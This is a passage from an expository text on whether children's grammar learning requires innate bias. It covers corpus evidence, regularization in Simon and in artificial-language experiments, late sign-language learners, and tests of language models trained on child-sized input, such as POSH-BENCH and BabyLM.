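Legate and Yang argue that the evidence for the question rule is too rare by comparing it with the evidence that English sentences need a subject. English-speaking children often leave out the subject until they are about three. Sentences like "There's a dog" are part of the evidence that it is required, because "there" is present mainly to fill the subject position. These sentences make up about 1.2% of the adult sentences that Legate and Yang sampled from CHILDES. They reason that if children settle two either-or choices at about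 the same age, the evidence for each should be about equally common. Decisive questions are 40 times rarer in speech to Nina than these sentences are in the sample, so they conclude that children don't learn the question rule from such questions.

The comparison assumes that every relevant sentence is equally informative, but in Hsu and Chater's calculations, one use of "donate" saved at least 16 times as many bits as one relevant question without "that". Legate and Yang also assume that children know the question rule by three years and two months, the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment. According to Yang and colleagues, the children under about four years and seven months formed only 38% of the questions correctly, while the older ones formed 80% correctly. Children may therefore have much longer to learn the rule than Legate and Yang allow. But none of the children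 made the error that the first-auxiliary rule predicts, which is the strongest evidence that they never adopt that rule.

Legate and Yang also point out that a learner with no innate guidance would have many other rules to reject, such as moving the last auxiliary, or moving an auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. Some of these are easier to refute than the first-auxiliary rule. In "The little boy will win", the auxiliary is the fourth word, and four isn't prime, so "Will the little boy win?" refutes the prime-number rule. A learner still needs a way to decide which of countless odd rules to consider.

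If decisive questions are very rare, the evidence that children converge on the same rule is also weaker. Pullum and Scholz note that an adult who had learned the wrong rule would rarely reveal it, so such people could go unnoticed.

### Reflexives, "wanna" and "one"

In a newer count from 2026, Yang and colleagues searched a collection of 100 million words and classed 0.22% of sentences as decisive for the question rule, about seven times the rate in speech to Nina. But more than 60% of the collection is written text, and they designed the search to catch too many sentences rather than too few. Their description suggests that it would also catch "Do you want the toy that's on the table?", which isn't decisive because it also fits the first-auxiliary rule.

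In "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", the reflexive "himself" has to mean the dad. A child could learn this from sentences where a reflexive follows several nouns but can refer to only one of them. Yang and colleagues found that 0.067% of sentences had a reflexive after at least two nouns or pronouns. This figure is also probably too high, because it includes every such sentence, not just those a child could learn the rule from. At that rate, a child would hear at most about 1,700 useful sentences among 2.5 million.

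They give a figure of zero for "wanna" because no grammatical sentence can directly show that "Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong. Yet they cite a 2024 study in which children judged such sentences much as adults do by three years and eleven months. Other studies found that children keep making the error in their own speech. Hsu and Chater's learner would need centuries to learn this restriction from sentences alone, so "wanna" is a better example of poor evidence than the question rule.

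Pullum and Scholz also tested a claim about the word "one". The linguist C. L. Baker had argued that children need unusual circumstances to learn that "one" can stand for more than a single noun. They might have to hear "John has a blue glass but Alice doesn't have one" when Alice plainly has a glass of another color. Pullum and Scholz quickly found such evidence in a television script. One character asks where to find a man who is sensitive, supportive and giving, and another replies that she has "never seen one up close". She has obviously seen a man, so "one" must stand for "man" together with the description.

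### How adults respond to errors

Children often hear disapproval, but it is usually about what they are doing and seldom about their grammar. Hart and Risley counted an average of five prohibitions an hour in professional families and 11 in families on welfare. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found in 1970 that parents' approval depended on whether what the child said was true, so parents were more likely to correct a false but grammatical sentence than a true but ungrammatical one.

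Parents rephrase children's errors. If a child says "I falled down", a parent may ask, "You fell down?" Chouinard and Clark (2003) studied five children learning English or French between the ages of two and four. Adults rephrased sentences that contained errors more often than they repeated correct ones. The children often repeated the corrected words or acknowledged them, and they objected when the adult had misunderstood. This suggests that the children noticed the difference between their own wording and the adult's.

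The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued in 1993 that such feedback is too unreliable for children to depend on, because parents also repeat and question correct sentences. By his calculation, a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure from parents' reactions that it was wrong. He added that no form of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all kinds of errors. His calculation may underestimate how much rephrasing helps, since a parent who says "fell" right after a child says "falled" gives the correct form as well as a hint that something was wrong. But children may notice corrections without needing them. Tsimane and Tseltal children, whom adults seldom address, presumably get few corrections and learn to talk anyway.

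Feedback also depends on the child making the error. Children don't seem to say "Can the boy who swim will win?", so parents have nothing to rephrase, and feedback can't explain how children learn the question rule.

### What children never hear

Pullum and Scholz compare learning from a sentence's absence to learning about houses. Nobody tells children that dressers don't have faucets, but they come to believe it after seeing enough dressers. In *What can be learned from positive data?*, Chater (2004) makes a similar point about science. Scientists observe only what happens, so if learning without negative evidence required innate knowledge of the subject, cosmologists would need innate knowledge of cosmology.

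Chater gives the example of the rule that verbs agree with nouns, which allows "the cow sings" and "the cows sing" but not "the cows sings". The rule might take tens or hundreds of bits to state, but it excludes about half of the sentences that a learner without it would expect, so it saves about one bit per sentence. A child who hears several million sentences a year would very quickly save more bits than the rule takes to state.

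Scholz's example of "wombat" and "soliloquy" is a problem for a learner that treats every absence as a rule, but not for one that considers how often it should have heard something. Suppose each word occurs in one clause out of 100,000. By chance, they would occur together in one clause out of 10 billion, so not hearing them together in a few million clauses is not evidence of a rule against combining them. Hearing "the cows sing" thousands of times and "the cows sings" almost never is much stronger evidence of a rule. But the child must already group sentences in a useful way to know what to expect, and the sentences alone don't determine the grouping.

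### Errors in the speech children hear

Mothers' speech to small children contains few obvious errors. In the 1970s, Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman found only one disfluent utterance in a sample of 1,500. At that rate, a child who heard 2.5 million utterances by age three would still hear nearly 1,700 disfluent ones, about twice the number of decisive questions the child would hear at Nina's rate. Overheard conversation probably contains more false starts and unfinished sentences than mothers' speech does.

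Even the useful examples can contain errors. One of the 14 decisive questions in Nina's recordings was "What's the name of the man you were yesterday with?", which places the auxiliary correctly but misplaces "yesterday". Grammatical sentences can mislead a learner too. Yang and colleagues found reflexives that don't follow the usual rule, as in a sentence about animals building a nest "in front of themselves". A child who dropped a rule after one exception would lose many correct rules, so children must be able to keep a rule despite some evidence against it.

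## Learners given inconsistent, late or too little input

Most children learn from fluent speakers who make occasional mistakes, so unusual cases help to separate what a child contributes from what other people have to provide. A few children have learned from parents who made mistakes constantly, but used the language more consistently than their parents did. However, at least one child heard plenty of fluent speech and learned little from it, and people who start learning their first language late in childhood often never master it.

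### Simon

Simon, a deaf boy, learned American Sign Language (ASL) only from his deaf parents. Both had learned it after age 15 and, like most late learners, used its grammar inconsistently. An ASL verb of motion has several parts that each carry meaning, much as English word endings do. The handshape, for example, can show whether a vehicle or a plane is moving. In *When learners surpass their models*, Singleton and Newport (2004) tested Simon on these verbs at age seven and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers.

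Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014) give some of the scores in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, a mathematical paper that reuses the earlier title. Simon's parents produced the correct movements and locations about 65% to 75% of the time. Simon scored about 20 points higher, matching the children of native signers. His handshapes were less consistently correct. One parent used the right handshape for a plane 44% of the time, the other 11%, and Simon 67%. For vehicles, his father used a particular wrong handshape 67% of the time, his mother 47%, and Simon 73%.

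Hudson Kam and Newport (2009) point out in *Getting it right by getting it wrong* that the vehicle error suggests Simon wasn't learning from better signers. He seems to have taken whichever form his parents used most and used it more often than they did. This made him more accurate when their most common form was right and less accurate when it was wrong. He could get the handshape for the plane right, even though his parents usually got it wrong, if they used the correct handshape more often than any single wrong one.

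Mandelshtam and Komarova show that a very simple learner would do the same. It chooses between two forms, and each time it hears one, it raises the probability of using that form by a fixed step of 1/*L*, up to a maximum of 1. If its teachers use the first form λ times as often as the second, then in the long run the learner's average frequency for the first form is

1 + (1/*L*) × [(*L* + 1)/(λ^(*L*+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

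The frequency the formula gives for the learner is always higher than the teachers' own if they use the form more than half the time. Simon's parents used the wrong vehicle handshape 57% of the time on average. With steps of one tenth, the formula gives 74%, close to Simon's 73%. With steps of one hundredth, it gives 97%, though the learner takes longer to reach it. Because the step size can be chosen freely, the close match proves little about Simon. If the teachers used a correct form only 40% of the time, and a single wrong form otherwise, the learner would use the correct one 19% of the time.

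Mandelshtam and Komarova say that their learner has no explicit innate biases. It has no built-in knowledge of grammar, but it does have an inductive bias in the broad sense, because it does not copy its teachers' proportions even though doing so would fit the same data at least as well.

### Experiments with artificial languages

Simon is one child, and researchers could not control what he saw. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, therefore taught people small artificial languages. In the first experiment, 40 adults watched videos and heard sentences describing them. Each adult heard a short word, a little like "the", after 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the nouns, at random. The adults later used the word about as often as they had heard it.

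Children aged five to seven learned a simpler language called Sillyspeak from an experimenter with toys. In some versions the short word was missing from 40% of noun phrases, and in others two or four rarer words took its place. Of the 22 children who learned an inconsistent version, 19 followed a strict pattern when they spoke, with at most one exception each, compared with two of 12 adults.

The children settled on different patterns. Eight always used the main extra word, and eight never used any extra word. One settled on a rare word, another used the main word only after objects, and a third blended two rare words into a new one. The experimenter had first taught the nouns on their own, which may explain why so many children dropped the extra word. Counting those lessons, only 35% of the nouns children heard were followed by the extra word in the version that left it out 40% of the time.

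In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2022) removed this complication by putting a short word after every noun in a sentence, usually the main word and otherwise one of its rivals. The table shows how often people used the main word themselves.

| How often they heard the main word | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, with one rival at 33% | 86% | – | 67% |
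| 60%, with one rival at 40% | 73% | 60% | 63% |
| 40%, with one rival at 20% and ten at 4% each | 81% | 49% | 45% |

How often the younger children used a word depended on how common it was compared with the alternatives. When a word they heard 40% of the time was the most common option, they used it 81% of the time, but when there was a more common alternative, they used it only about 27% of the time. Each group had only eight to 16 people, but the younger children went well beyond their input in all three languages.

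Children did learn variation that was predictable, however. In another version of the first language, four of the six nouns always took one word and two always took the other word. Each word was exactly as common as before, but the noun now determined which one was used. Children used the right word more than 80% of the time with both kinds of noun. Real languages are full of predictable exceptions such as "went", and a learner that always preferred the most common form would never stop saying "goed".

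Children may also know more than their speech shows. In the 60% language, the younger children rated sentences with the rarer word almost as highly as those with the main one, though the ratings varied between studies.

The experiments point to a bias in the learner, because children and adults with the same input ended up with different systems. The bias doesn't have to be specific to language. In older experiments, people guessed which of two lights would flash next. One light flashed on a random 70% of trials. Adults usually chose it about 70% of the time, so they were right about 58% of the time. Young children were more likely to keep choosing the more common light, which would be right 70% of the time if they chose it on every trial.

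Adults also regularize if the input is inconsistent enough. When Hudson Kam and Newport exposed adults to a main word 60% of the time and 16 alternatives 2.5% of the time each, the adults used the main word almost 90% of the time. One explanation for why children regularize even mildly inconsistent input is that their weaker memories cannot store the variation. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* argues that this is probably not the main reason, because limiting people's memory does not reliably make them regularize more.

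### Correcting a language or replacing it

Whether Simon learned his target faithfully depends on whether that target was his parents' signing, which he changed, or ASL as native signers use it. He came closer to native ASL than his parents did in most respects, but moved further from it with vehicles. He had no way to tell where his parents' most common form was wrong. Favoring the most common form removes errors that vary from one occasion to the next, but it strengthens an error that the teachers usually make.

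Deaf children in Nicaragua had no established sign language to learn until pupils at schools in the west of the country created one in the 1970s and 1980s. Later pupils learned it from earlier ones. The older signers used space inconsistently as part of their grammar, for instance to show which person a verb referred to. Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola found in 2001 that the later group used space more systematically, and traced the change to children aged ten or younger. As Hudson Kam and Newport note, there are no detailed records of what each child saw and then produced, so nobody can measure the improvement as precisely as Simon's. But the younger children's grammar clearly differed from that of the people they learned from.

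Children sometimes change a consistent pattern. *Innovation of Word Order Harmony Across Development* describes an experiment with artificial languages in which adjectives always came on one side of the noun and numbers on the other. Adults reproduced this pattern perfectly, but children typically replaced it with an order they preferred, putting the noun first in both kinds of phrase or last in both. The training was brief, though. With enough evidence, children can overcome a preference of this kind, as those who grow up with French do when they learn to say *deux chats noirs*, literally "two cats black".

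The argument from grammar is that children reliably reach the right target. These cases support a narrower claim, that children reliably find a consistent system, usually based on the most common patterns around them. For most children that system is the right target, because nearly everyone they listen to speaks the language fluently.

### Fluent speech without conversation

Jim, the hearing child mentioned earlier, had deaf parents and learned little English from television. When researchers first studied him, at three years and nine months, his sentences were about as long as those of a typical child a year younger, and some were badly formed, such as "My mommy my house ǝ play ball", where "ǝ" is an indistinct vowel. According to Dąbrowska, he supplied the necessary word endings and small grammatical words 37% of the time. Other children whose sentences were equally short supplied them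 64% to 81% of the time. Jim did not sign either, although he saw his parents signing to each other.

Once adults began talking with him individually, his English improved quickly. By six years and 11 months he scored above the average for his age on most measures, so a language disorder can't explain the slow start.

Simon learned far more, even though his parents' signing had a great many grammatical errors and the English on television has few. His parents were signing to him, presumably about things he could see or wanted. A television program doesn't adjust to what a child is looking at or respond when the child speaks.

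Conversation with adults gave Jim more speech, speech about his surroundings and a chance to reply all at once, so his case can't show which of these mattered. It also doesn't show that children need constant attention from adults, since Tseltal children learn to talk without it. But Tseltal children share their surroundings with the people they overhear, and the children can join in.

### A first language late in childhood

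More than 90% of deaf children are born into hearing families (Nielson and Mayberry, 2025, *Production of real signs but not pseudosigns affected by age of acquisition*). Many of them cannot hear enough speech to learn it and see no sign language at home, so they may not have full access to any language until they reach a school where people sign. Missing out on language in early childhood is otherwise extremely rare, and studies of deaf adults have linked learning to sign late with lasting deficits (Henner, Caldwell-Harris and colleagues, 2016, *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills*).

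Age makes any new language harder to learn, but it doesn't fully explain the difficulties of people who learn their first language late. *ERP correlates of intramodal and crossmodal L2 acquisition* cites studies of deaf people who learned English as a second language. Those who had learned ASL at the usual age did as well in English as hearing people who also learned it as a second language. Those who had started ASL between the ages of six and 13 did worse, so the disadvantage of a late first language carries over to the next one. The late starters had also missed years of ordinary conversation, which may have held them back in other ways.

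An early start seems to help even when the teachers are beginners. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* cites a study of deaf children whose hearing parents introduced them to ASL. Those who started by six months had vocabularies as large as the comparison group's. This is evidence about words, not grammar, but it fits with Simon's success. Children can apparently learn well from imperfect signing in their first years, but fluent signing that begins at age ten may come too late.

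In Austin and colleagues' experiments, children aged seven and eight already treated inconsistent input much as adults did. Nobody has shown a causal link between this and the difficulty of learning a first language late.

### Developmental language disorder

Some children have lasting difficulty with language even when they get ordinary input at the usual age. Doctors call this developmental language disorder if no other condition, such as deafness or a brain injury, explains it. In a 2016 survey of schoolchildren in Surrey, England, Courtenay Norbury and colleagues found that about 7.6% had a language disorder of unknown origin, or roughly two in a class of 30. Another 2.3% had a language disorder and an intellectual disability or another medical diagnosis.

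Grammar is often one of the main problems. English-speaking children with the disorder may say things like "Yesterday he walk home" for years after other children have stopped, though most still learn to hold a conversation. Researchers identify the disorder partly by comparing test scores with those of other children the same age, so the 7.6% figure would change with a stricter or looser cut-off and does not mark a natural boundary between success and failure.

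The claim that children learn grammar reliably therefore needs an exception for about one child in 13. The disorder runs in families, and twin studies suggest that genes contribute to it. Many of these children hear nearly the same speech as siblings who learn without trouble, so the difference probably lies largely in the learner.

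## Innate bias and the test from machine learners

Linguists cannot remove a child's innate biases to see how learning changes, but they can do something similar by training machines with quite different biases on about as much language as a child hears.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Every learner that generalizes has an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit its data equally well. Suppose there are *m* strings that a child has never heard. Each could belong to the language or not, so 2^*m* possible languages fit everything the child has heard. If "Will the boy who can swim win?" and "Can the boy who swim will win?" are among the unheard strings, each belongs to exactly half of these languages. A learner with no preference among the languages would therefore give each question a 50% chance of being grammatical, however much it had heard.

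For a learner that works with probabilities, the bias is its prior. After it has heard some data, the odds of grammar A against grammar B are

(prior of A / prior of B) × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B)

If both grammars predict the data equally well, the second fraction is 1 and the prior determines which grammar is more probable. Even a neural network with no built-in grammar has a bias, which comes from its architecture, its training method and the initial values of its connections rather than from an explicit list of priors. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) warns that this bias dominates the result when a network gets only as much data as a child.

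Nativists and empiricists disagree about whether any of the child's bias is specific to language, and this can be hard to determine. A preference for simple rules is clearly general. An expectation that phrases nest inside other phrases looks more specific to language, but Perfors and colleagues point out in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* that people also use nested structures for family trees and plans.

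### Questions for Jabba the Hutt

The best-known evidence about the child's bias comes from *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (Crain and Nakayama, 1987), in which thirty children aged three to five questioned a Jabba the Hutt doll. One experimenter would say, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy," and the child had to turn this into a direct question. Another experimenter made Jabba answer yes or no.

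The children asked 168 questions about the test sentences and got 101 right. The other 67 contained these errors:

| Error | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Extra auxiliary | Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy? | 39 |
| Starting again | Is the boy that is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy? | 15 |
| Other | – | 13 |
| Moving the first auxiliary | Is the boy that watching Mickey Mouse is happy? | 0 |

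Crain and Nakayama concluded that children only ever consider structural rules. Their finding of zero errors like "the boy that watching" is striking, but the children may have avoided that phrase because they had hardly ever heard "that watching". The most common error is also ambiguous. A child who says "Is the boy who is being kissed by his mother is happy?" might have copied either "is" to the front, and nobody can tell which because the two words are identical.

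In 2008 Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine tested children aged six and seven with other auxiliaries. The children got only about 65% of the questions right, and Perfors and colleagues report that they occasionally said things like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?" The first-auxiliary rule predicts this error, and the resulting "who run" sounds less odd than "that watching". So children do sometimes make the error, but too rarely for many of them to be following the rule.

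### A general learner that chose nested phrases

If children have a bias toward structural rules, they might have learned it. Perfors and colleagues tested this idea with an idealized learner that could represent two kinds of grammar. Hierarchical grammars build sentences from nested phrases, while linear grammars include simple lists and grammars that add words only at one end. The learner gave each type the same starting probability. Within each type, it favored short grammars that made the observed sentences probable.

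Its data were the 2,336 sentence patterns from adults' speech to Adam. On the eight most common patterns, a memorized list scored best because generalizing gained little. On the full set, the best hierarchical grammar was about 10^135 times as probable as the best linear one. A hierarchical grammar was already ahead after one hour of conversation, recorded when Adam was two years and three months old.

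The hierarchical grammars also allowed "Can eagles that are alive fly?", although the data contained no question like it. Simple questions showed that an auxiliary, a noun phrase and a verb can form a question. Statements such as "Eagles that are alive can fly" showed that a noun phrase can contain a relative clause. Together these rules allow the complex question and rule out "Are eagles that alive can fly?" The main linear grammars allowed neither question.

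The result depends on some favorable assumptions. The learner already knew every word's part of speech, and it didn't have to find most of the competing grammars because Perfors and colleagues wrote them. When they counted every repetition of a sentence as separate evidence, the linear grammars scored much higher. The hierarchical grammars scored higher again only when the model allowed for speakers who sometimes repeat a stored sentence instead of building a new one. The larger of the two hierarchical grammars also accepted 84 of the 191 ungrammatical patterns in the recordings, so it was far from a full grammar of English.

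The learner needed less speech to learn that English has nested phrases than to learn all the rules for building them. A child could likewise learn the general principle very early and then use it to learn particular rules. By the time researchers could test the child, this learned bias would be hard to distinguish from an innate one.

### What language models can test

Perfors and colleagues' learner never had to search through all possible grammars. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict words, do have to find their own solutions, and can work with ordinary text. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) explains that a test of nativism requires a general learner that ends up preferring the right linguistic rules without any innate bias specific to language.

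If such a learner succeeded with a child's input, linguists could no longer argue that the input is too poor for any general learner. Its success would not show that children learn the same way. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be either the input or the learner.

The networks did poorly in early tests on the question rule. In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on 9.6 million words of conversation with children. Both learned to predict the text well, but the complex questions they formed fitted a rule based on word order better than the structural rule.

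### The POSH-BENCH experiments

Yang and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026. They trained networks on 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range of estimates for what children hear by age five, and on 100 million words, an amount they associate with early adolescence. About three quarters of the text in the three smaller sets was transcribed speech, including conversations with children and film subtitles. The rest was simple written English.

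For the three smaller sets, they removed the direct evidence for the question rule and for the rule for reflexives such as "himself". They checked 1,000 of the remaining candidate questions and found none that could teach the question rule directly. They estimated that about 30 useful sentences with reflexives remained among 1.5 million sentences.

They then tested the networks on POSH-BENCH, a collection of minimal pairs, which are pairs of similar sentences where one is grammatical and the other is not. A network passes if it finds the grammatical sentence more predictable, so guessing would score 50%. There are nine groups of 500 pairs, covering four phenomena:

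- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- **Reflexives:** "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself."
- **Islands**, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **"Wanna":** "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

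The table shows the percentage correct for transformers, the type of network behind most modern language models. The first three columns are for networks trained without the direct evidence. GPT-2 is an older OpenAI model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or several billion words, and GPT-5.4 is a much more recent one.

| Phenomenon | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million | GPT-2 | GPT-5.4 |
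|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 98.8 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 99.7 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 | 91.6 |

Trained on only 10 million words with no direct evidence, the transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that such rules can be learned only with innate syntax. Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference. At 50 million words, the score for questions was 53.8% without it and 54.1% with it, while the score for reflexives was slightly lower with it.

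But a score above chance doesn't show that a network has learned a structural rule. Yang and colleagues also tested a simple model that only tracks sequences of up to five words. Trained on 10 million words, it beat the transformer on questions, with 60.7%, and roughly matched it on "wanna", with 77.4%. "Who do you wanna laugh?" is only five words long, so a model can reject it without representing phrases.

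The averages also combine very different scores. After training on 100 million words, the transformers got 91% of pairs like "The boy said the girl likes herself" right, but only 55% of pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself". A learner could pass the first kind by matching the reflexive to the nearest noun. For questions, the transformers scored 58% when the subject contained a clause like "who did read the book" and close to 50% with clauses like "who the boy did see".

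Scores on questions fell slightly as the training sets grew with more text of the same kind. Models trained on Wikipedia had higher raw scores on questions than those trained on childlike text at every training-set size, although Yang and colleagues say that childlike text was better for learning questions. At 100 million words, transformers trained on Wikipedia scored 60.4% and those trained on childlike text scored 51.9%. Wikipedia's longer sentences may contain more useful evidence about structure than everyday speech.

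Children do better than the transformers with less language input. By about age six they interpret reflexives correctly 89% of the time, compared with the transformers' 73% after 100 million words. Crain and Nakayama's older children formed 80% of their questions correctly, and they had to produce each question themselves instead of choosing between two. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but that difference makes the children's performance more impressive.

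GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on all nine groups of pairs. Yang and colleagues included it mainly to check that the pairs were sound, and they asked it directly which sentence in each pair was grammatical. Its training text probably included linguistics papers that discuss such sentences, but its scores still show that a machine can learn to make these distinctions reliably without a child's innate bias.

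### Building in a bias

If small networks lack the right bias, researchers can try to supply one. Yang and colleagues tried three, using 10 million words of text:

1. They first trained the network on strings of matching brackets, to get it used to nested patterns.
2. They steered the network's attention toward words that were close in the sentence's grammatical structure, which they obtained from parsing software.
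3. They made the network concentrate on nearby words at first and relaxed this with each pass through the text, to imitate a child's growing memory.

On three general tests of English grammar, the network with the grammatical structure did best. On POSH-BENCH the differences were much smaller, and no bias helped with everything. Grammatical structure helped with questions and reflexives, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands. Yang and colleagues suggest that children may need several biases working together, although other ways of building in the same biases might have worked better.

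In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths (2025) gave a network its bias through training. They defined a prior over simple artificial languages and drew many languages from it. The network learned these one after another, while they adjusted its starting values so that it would learn the next one faster. Afterwards it could learn a new artificial language from a few examples, much as a Bayesian learner would. It could also train on millions of words of real English, though the gains there were modest. The experiment shows that a network can have a strong bias without containing any written rules. It doesn't show that a general bias is enough, because the prior was about languages.

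Hundreds of other design choices affect a network's bias, and the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, lets researchers compare them. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) says the competition aims to close the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. Contestants can train on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules limit training to ten passes through the text but do not limit computing power. In 2025, the model that won the 10-million-word track on language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and its training hid easy words less often than hard ones.

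*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared winners from the first three contests with models from related studies. Models trained on realistic amounts of text still generally scored below people on grammar tests. Using more childlike text had mixed effects, and putting easier sentences first, as parents roughly do, didn't consistently help.

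Bazin and colleagues also found that the winners' training was not very childlike. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's text was conversation with children, and the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used none. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times processes a billion words, whereas a child hears each sentence once. Many winners also fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides of it, which a listener can't do. The 2026 contest added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*), so researchers can start to test whether these results extend beyond English.

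### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky has objected that language models would learn a language impossible for humans as easily as a real one. If he is right, the models' bias can't explain why human languages have the rules they do. Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2024) tested the objection in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 networks on altered versions of 100 million words of English. In some versions they shuffled the words of each sentence or reversed part of it. In another, they put the marker showing whether a verb was singular or plural four words after the verb, a rule that depends on counting.

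The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. The difference was large for randomly shuffled sentences but small for the counting rule. A general preference for text in which nearby words predict one another could explain why shuffled sentences were hard, even if the networks had no bias specific to grammar.

Later studies used more languages. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 could mostly tell each of 12 real languages from its altered versions, but did not cleanly separate the real languages as a group from the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) used a wider set of languages and alterations, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily.

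So GPT-2's bias against impossible languages, if it has one, seems weaker than the human one. This supports the nativist claim that people have a special bias, but does not show that learning a real language requires that bias. A learner that could also have learned a counting rule may still learn English if its data are good enough.

### The nativist reply and the answers to it

Nativists can accept the networks' successes and still reject the conclusion. *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir, 2023) argues that networks fail to separate whether a sentence is grammatical from how likely anyone is to say it. People can recognize Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical even though it is nonsense. Katzir also distinguishes what people know from how well they perform. Someone who stumbles over a complicated sentence can often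 work it out with more time, but Katzir saw nothing comparable in the networks. Models that reason at length before they answer have since weakened that contrast.

Minimal pairs are an easier test than people face in ordinary life. Bazin and colleagues cite a 2024 argument by Leivada and others that people can judge a sentence without seeing a slightly different one beside it. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Hu and others, which found that the probability a model gives to a sentence depends mainly on its meaning. Researchers try to cancel this out by pairing sentences with similar meanings, but that isn't always possible.

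The most direct challenge to the networks' success is *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, by Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir (2024). Earlier tests had suggested that networks could learn about islands, but Lan and colleagues tested exceptions to the island rules. "Which letter did she burn the envelope without reading?" is bad, but "Which letter did she burn without reading?" is fine, because the letter is also what she burned. The networks they tested, including some trained on far more text than a child hears, did not handle such exceptions adequately.

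When Lan and colleagues added examples of these constructions to one network's training text, the network improved considerably. They tentatively conclude that the network could learn the pattern but ordinary text had too few examples. They argue that if a powerful general learner can't learn the pattern from more text than a child hears, the child must be getting help from an innate bias.

This is a good argument that children have a better bias than those networks, but weaker evidence that the bias is specific to language. Neither Perfors and colleagues' learner nor the networks in *How poor is the stimulus?* started with a built-in preference for structural rules in language. Both learned from speech to children, but the learner chose structural grammars while the networks favored word order. So one general learner's failure doesn't show that every general learner would fail on the same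 input.

Children also get information that text leaves out. They usually know something about what the speaker means. Yedetore and Kim found in 2024 that some networks rely more on sentence structure when forming questions if their training includes the meanings of sentences. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children also learn language, so sight is not essential, but a blind child still shares a situation with the speaker.

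Empiricists also doubt that innate grammar would solve the problem. In *Child language acquisition*, Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) reviewed proposals for innate knowledge in five areas, including structural rules and reflexives, and concluded that such knowledge would not make the child's task easier. A child born with the idea of a subject, for example, would still have to work out which words in English sentences are subjects.

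The complaint that test scores are not knowledge applies to children as well. Researchers use children's answers to a few dozen questions to infer that they know the structural rule. If a network gave the same answers and made the same kinds of errors, nativists would need further evidence to show that only the child knows the rule.

### Bias or input

Nobody has yet trained a general learner to match a five-year-old's knowledge of grammar using only what a five-year-old has heard. Nor has anyone shown that a learner with a specific innate grammar built in can do so. Yang and colleagues' network with grammatical structure came closest to testing the second approach, but the extra information helped with only some of the rules. The child's advantage could come from knowledge of grammar, a better general way of learning, access to meaning, or a mixture of these.

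Researchers would have to vary the bias and the input independently to separate these explanations. Most studies change one while leaving the other unlike a child's. Training a network on speech along with the situations it was spoken in, then testing it on exceptions as well as simple pairs, would be a fairer test than any so far. If the network still failed where children succeed, the case for a special bias would be stronger, although nativists would have to show that the bias is specific to language.

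The argument from grammar does not depend on settling this dispute. GPT-5.4's scores suggest that a machine can make up for lacking the child's bias if it has enough text, at least for the four phenomena in POSH-BENCH. But Bazin and colleagues note that modern models typically train on trillions of words. A child who heard a million words a month, the upper end of the estimates, would need more than 80,000 years to hear one trillion.

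## How far adult native speakers differ in their grammar

Some adult native speakers misunderstand English sentences only six words long, and others can't add a regular ending to an unfamiliar word. These findings bear directly on the third premise of the argument from grammar, that children converge reliably. They also matter for tests of language models, which score the models against rules that all adult speakers supposedly know.

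### The convergence claim

Linguists have stated the claim strongly. Chomsky wrote that the people in a speech community develop "essentially the same language", and thought only innate restrictions on the child could explain this. Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin wrote in 1999 that children in one community "all learn the same grammar". Martin Nowak and his co-authors wrote in 2001 that such children "reliably learn the same grammar".

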